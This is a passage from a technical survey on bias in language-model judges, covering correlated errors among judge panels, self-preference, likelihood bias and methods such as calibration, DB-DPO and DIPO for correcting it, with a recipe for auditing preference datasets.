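Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

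The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad judge.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. The panel outperformed every individual judge, but because the judges' errors were correlated, it was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A judge from a new family therefore adds more than a new prompt for a model already on the panel, though neither adds much once the panel has a few families.

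These studies measured errors of every kind. Neither shows how much of the correlation comes from a shared preference for predictable text.

### Narrower questions

A judge might be fairer if its task left less room for opinion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that the judge checks separately. For programming, they used 5,685 tests from 177 problems, and the judge had to say whether a program would pass each test, which can be checked by running the program.

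The table gives the study's self-preference ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a judge wrongly passes its own failures no more often than those of unrelated models. The last column gives the ratio when the majority vote of all five models replaces the judge's verdicts.

| Model whose programs are judged | Judging alone | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
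| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Objective criteria did not prevent self-preference. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly. It seldom passed other models' failures, so a rate twenty times higher for its own failures can still be fairly small.

The panel passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models, even though GPT-5 had only one vote in five. Some of GPT-5's mistakes must therefore look right to other models, so part of the 20.15 probably comes from errors that are hard to spot. Difficulty does not explain all of it, since GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge.

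On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1, and only two of the twelve judges showed clear self-preference. Rubrics and single scores produced much less self-preference on this test than pairwise comparison. More reasoning did not help; GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide margins of error.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them subjective. After they adjusted for general leniency, GPT-5's scores for itself were about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel's, and Gemma 3 4B's were almost 11 points higher. Self-preference was greater on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy.

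The main drawback of rubrics is the work of writing them, and checking criteria one at a time multiplies the number of queries. If a program can check a criterion, running it takes less compute than querying a judge and avoids self-preference altogether. Developers therefore need a judge mostly for the criteria that are hardest to make objective.

Giving the judge a reference answer is another way to narrow its task. Likelihood metrics generally showed less self-preference with references, but Koyama and colleagues found mixed results for model judges. With human captions as references, GPT-4o's self-preference score fell from 1.08 to 0.55, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64 and Molmo-7B-D's from 0.86 to 2.62. These scores are relative to the other judges, so a rise could mean the references reduced the other judges' self-preference more. Developers should test whether references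 help their judge before paying for them.

Several smaller changes have also helped somewhat, including asking for a separate verdict on each quality, as Yang and colleagues did, putting corrected examples in the prompt, and replacing words with synonyms. Hiding the writers' names made little difference.

### Subtracting predictability

If a score is too high because a text is predictable, one can try to subtract the predictability. For a likelihood metric, this means subtracting the log-likelihood that the text has without the input:

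corrected score = log P(text | input) − log P(text)

Subtracting a text's log-likelihood without the input from its log-likelihood with the input measures how much more probable the input makes the text. Suppose a vague summary that would fit almost any article has a log-likelihood of −18 with the article and −20 without it, while a specific summary has −25 with the article and −55 without it. The vague summary scores higher on the plain metric, but after the subtraction it scores 2 and the specific summary scores 30.

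The correction requires only one more calculation per text, but it can stop the metric from penalising grammatical errors. If leaving out a necessary "the" lowers both log-likelihoods by 6, the corrected score doesn't change.

One could adjust a model judge's verdict by subtracting some multiple of the difference in log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues describe a related 2024 method that measures the bias in a model's predicted probabilities and subtracts it. They note that this is difficult for closed models, whose probabilities are often unavailable.

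Regression seems to offer a way to choose the multiple, by fitting the judge's scores to the texts' predictability and removing the part that predictability explains. In this example, the judge adds 1.5 points to every predictable answer, and the predictable answers are also better on average.

| Answer | Predictable? | True quality | Judge's score | After full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 7 | 8.5 | 5 |
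| B | Yes | 5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| C | No | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The judge's scores average 7.5 for the predictable answers and 4 for the others, so the regression attributes 3.5 points to predictability. Only 1.5 of those points are bias, but the correction also removes the other 2, which are a real difference in quality. It fixes the judge's error of ranking B above C but puts C above A, so the best answer is no longer first.

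Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a bias towards a fixed feature of the answers. In the example, the judge's scores are consistent with a bias of 1.5 and qualities of 7, 5, 6 and 2. They are equally consistent with a bias of 3.5 and qualities of 5, 3, 6 and 2, or with no bias and qualities equal to the scores. A statistical program will still report a single estimate, but its built-in assumptions determine which one.

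Xu and colleagues studied a preference for elaborate answers, but the same algebra applies to a response's log-likelihood under a particular judge. In their simulations, correcting for such a feature helped when it was nearly unrelated to quality and did harm once its correlation with quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. On real data, correction improved results on LLMBar, a test containing attractive but wrong answers, and made them worse on the SummEval summaries.

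In a test built so that elaboration was unrelated to quality, the correction worked well for biased judges. The share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified rose from 0.50 to 0.82. For a simulated unbiased judge, the share fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

They offer two solutions. One is to try the correction on at least ten answers with trusted labels and use it only if the judge's agreement with those labels improves. In 6,000 trial decisions, this check never approved a harmful correction, though they can't rule out an error rate of up to 6% from their sample. The other is to show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. Quality is equal by design, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the elaboration. Doing the same for predictability would require pairs of texts that match in quality but differ in predictability, which researchers have found hard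 to produce.

### Setting the correction with human labels

In the four-answer example, human ratings would solve the problem. The judge's score exceeds the true quality by 1.5 for both predictable answers and equals it for the other two, so a regression on this difference gives the right correction.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies a more general version of this idea to pairwise verdicts. It adjusts the probability that the judge gives to its choice to match how often people make the same choice, separately for different groups of pairs and levels of confidence. Suppose a judge gives its own family's answers a probability of about 0.8 in some group of pairs, but people prefer them only 70% of the time. The method would lower the probability to about 0.7. If people did prefer those answers 80% of the time, it would leave the probability unchanged, so it doesn't penalise a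 family for writing well.

The developer can name the groups that matter, such as pairs in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's family. The method can also reduce biases that nobody has named, if its numerical representation of the texts captures the pattern of errors. The paper proves that if it doesn't, the judge can stay biased on an unnamed group even when its probabilities look accurate overall. The paper's named groups don't include predictability, but a developer with access to the likelihoods could add it.

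On five sets of human preferences, the method reduced these errors and made the judge more accurate. The method needs human-labelled pairs that resemble the ones to be corrected. It also uses human preference as the standard, so if people also favour predictable text, that part of the bias will remain.

### Correcting the training

Xia and colleagues leave the AI labels as they are and correct the training that uses them. They start with many pairs labelled by a judge and a smaller set labelled by people, then have the judge label the human set too. This shows how the judge's labels distort the training loss. Their first method, DB-DPO, subtracts that distortion from the ordinary DPO loss:

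corrected loss = L(AI set, AI labels) − [ L(human set, AI labels) − L(human set, human labels) ]

L is the average DPO loss for a set of pairs and its labels. To do the same calculation with percentages, suppose a judge picks the more predictable response in 60% of 10,000 new pairs. In 500 pairs with human labels, the judge picks the more predictable response 58% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. The judge's bias is about 8 points, and subtracting that from 60% gives a corrected figure of 52% for the new pairs.

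The two sets often contain responses from different models, and the judge may be more biased on one set than on the other. DB-DPO therefore gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that the model that wrote the AI set would have been more likely to produce. This assumes that the two sets have similar prompts and that their responses overlap. If the human set contains nothing like the responses in the AI set, weighting can't show how the judge treats them. The theory behind DB-DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

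Their second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. At each step of training, the policy and the starting model write new responses, and the judge estimates how often the policy's are better. DIPO subtracts the judge's bias, estimated from the human set:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate − weighted average of (AI label − human label)

This requires new responses and new verdicts throughout training, so it takes more resources than DB-DPO. A variant, DIPO+, gives extra weight to the human labels.

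One of their experiments tests familiarity directly. They altered a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to favour responses to which it assigned a higher log-likelihood. They then trained a chatbot on the judge's labels plus a 20% share of trusted labels, which came from Claude Haiku 5.5 standing in for people. Haiku and a GPT model that had no part in training then compared the chatbot's responses with the preferred responses in an existing dataset.

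| Training method | Win rate, Haiku judging | Win rate, GPT judging |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed labels | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| DB-DPO | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| DPO on trusted labels only | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| Online IPO on mixed labels | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| DIPO | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| DIPO+ | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| Online IPO on trusted labels only | 63.6% | 59.1% |

IPO is the training method that DIPO modifies. The "trusted labels only" rows show what was possible when the whole dataset had trusted labels. DB-DPO closed about a third of the gap between mixed and trusted labels. The gains are about as large as the margins of error, which are about 1.9 points either way. These margins cover only the choice of test prompts, because the researchers trained each model once. DIPO+ did better, but its extra term also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may explain some of its lead.

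DB-DPO brought a similar improvement for summaries, where the judge was artificially biased towards length. It raised the win rate under Haiku from 71.8% to 74.6%, and from 67.1% to 69.5% when only 5% of the labels were trusted.

These comparisons don't include training on the trusted 20% alone, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed. The contribution could be small when the judge is poor. In the example with percentages, using the 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If they disagree on 33%, as the judge and Haiku did in the dialogue experiment, the standard error rises to about 2.6 points, and using the human labels alone would be better.

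Kohli cites a more general limit, which Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025. When a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Auditing a preference dataset

A developer who is building a preference dataset can check for likelihood bias before training on it. Most of the work is in recording the right information while collecting the labels:

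1. Have several models write the responses, and record who wrote each one and any models whose output the writer learned from. Have at least two judges from different families compare every pair in both orders, and save their probabilities as well as their choices.
2. Calculate each response's log-likelihood under each judge, given the prompt, and save the number of tokens too. If a judge's probabilities are unavailable, use an open model and mark the figures as approximate.
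3. Choose a random sample of pairs for people to rate, without showing them the writers or the verdicts. Get at least two ratings for each response.
4. Among pairs that people rated equal, count how often each judge picked the response that was more predictable to it.

An unbiased judge should pick the more predictable response in about half of the pairs that people rate equal. If it does so in 232 of 400 such pairs, or 58%, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error is 2.5 points. A smaller bias takes more data to detect. *Who Judges Matters* estimated a preference of about 54% for a typical difference in predictability, and an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size requires roughly 1,200 equally rated pairs. If people rate a fifth of pairs equal, finding that many means labelling about 6,000 pairs. With two labels per pair, at the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues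 estimated, this would cost around $8,000.

A regression can use the other pairs as well:

log-odds of choosing A = a + b × (human rating gap) + λ × (log-likelihood gap) + c × (length gap)

Each gap is A's value minus B's, and λ measures how strongly the judge favours predictable text at equal human rating and length. Because human ratings are noisy, controlling for them will not remove every real difference in quality, and λ may partly reflect the differences that remain. This is probably happening if averaging more ratings per response makes λ smaller. Fitting the same regression to the choices of a separate group of people is also useful. If their λ is as large as the judge's, the judge is no more biased towards predictable text than they are.

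Comparing several judges provides a further check. Suppose response A's log-likelihood exceeds B's by 20 under judge X and by 5 under judge Y, and the judges' log-odds of choosing A are 0.9 and 0.3, respectively. If the judges have the same standards, subtracting Y's log-odds from X's cancels out the quality of the responses and gives λ = 0.6 / 15 = 0.04. One pair of responses isn't enough to show that verdicts follow likelihood, but a consistent pattern over thousands of pairs would be good evidence. Judges with different standards could produce a similar pattern, so this check can't replace the human sample.

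If the audit finds a bias, the developer can use the same human labels to correct the verdicts or the training loss, but should hold some labels out to test whether the correction worked. Agreement on individual labels matters here because Dietz and colleagues cite a case in which automatic scores ranked systems exactly as people did, yet their correlation with people's individual ratings was as low as 0.12.

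The judge that labelled the data should not also evaluate the finished model. Dietz and colleagues used Umbrela, an automatic judge of relevance, to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 competition. Human assessors found that the results improved. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when Umbrela judged them, and between 0.68 and 0.72 when human assessors did.
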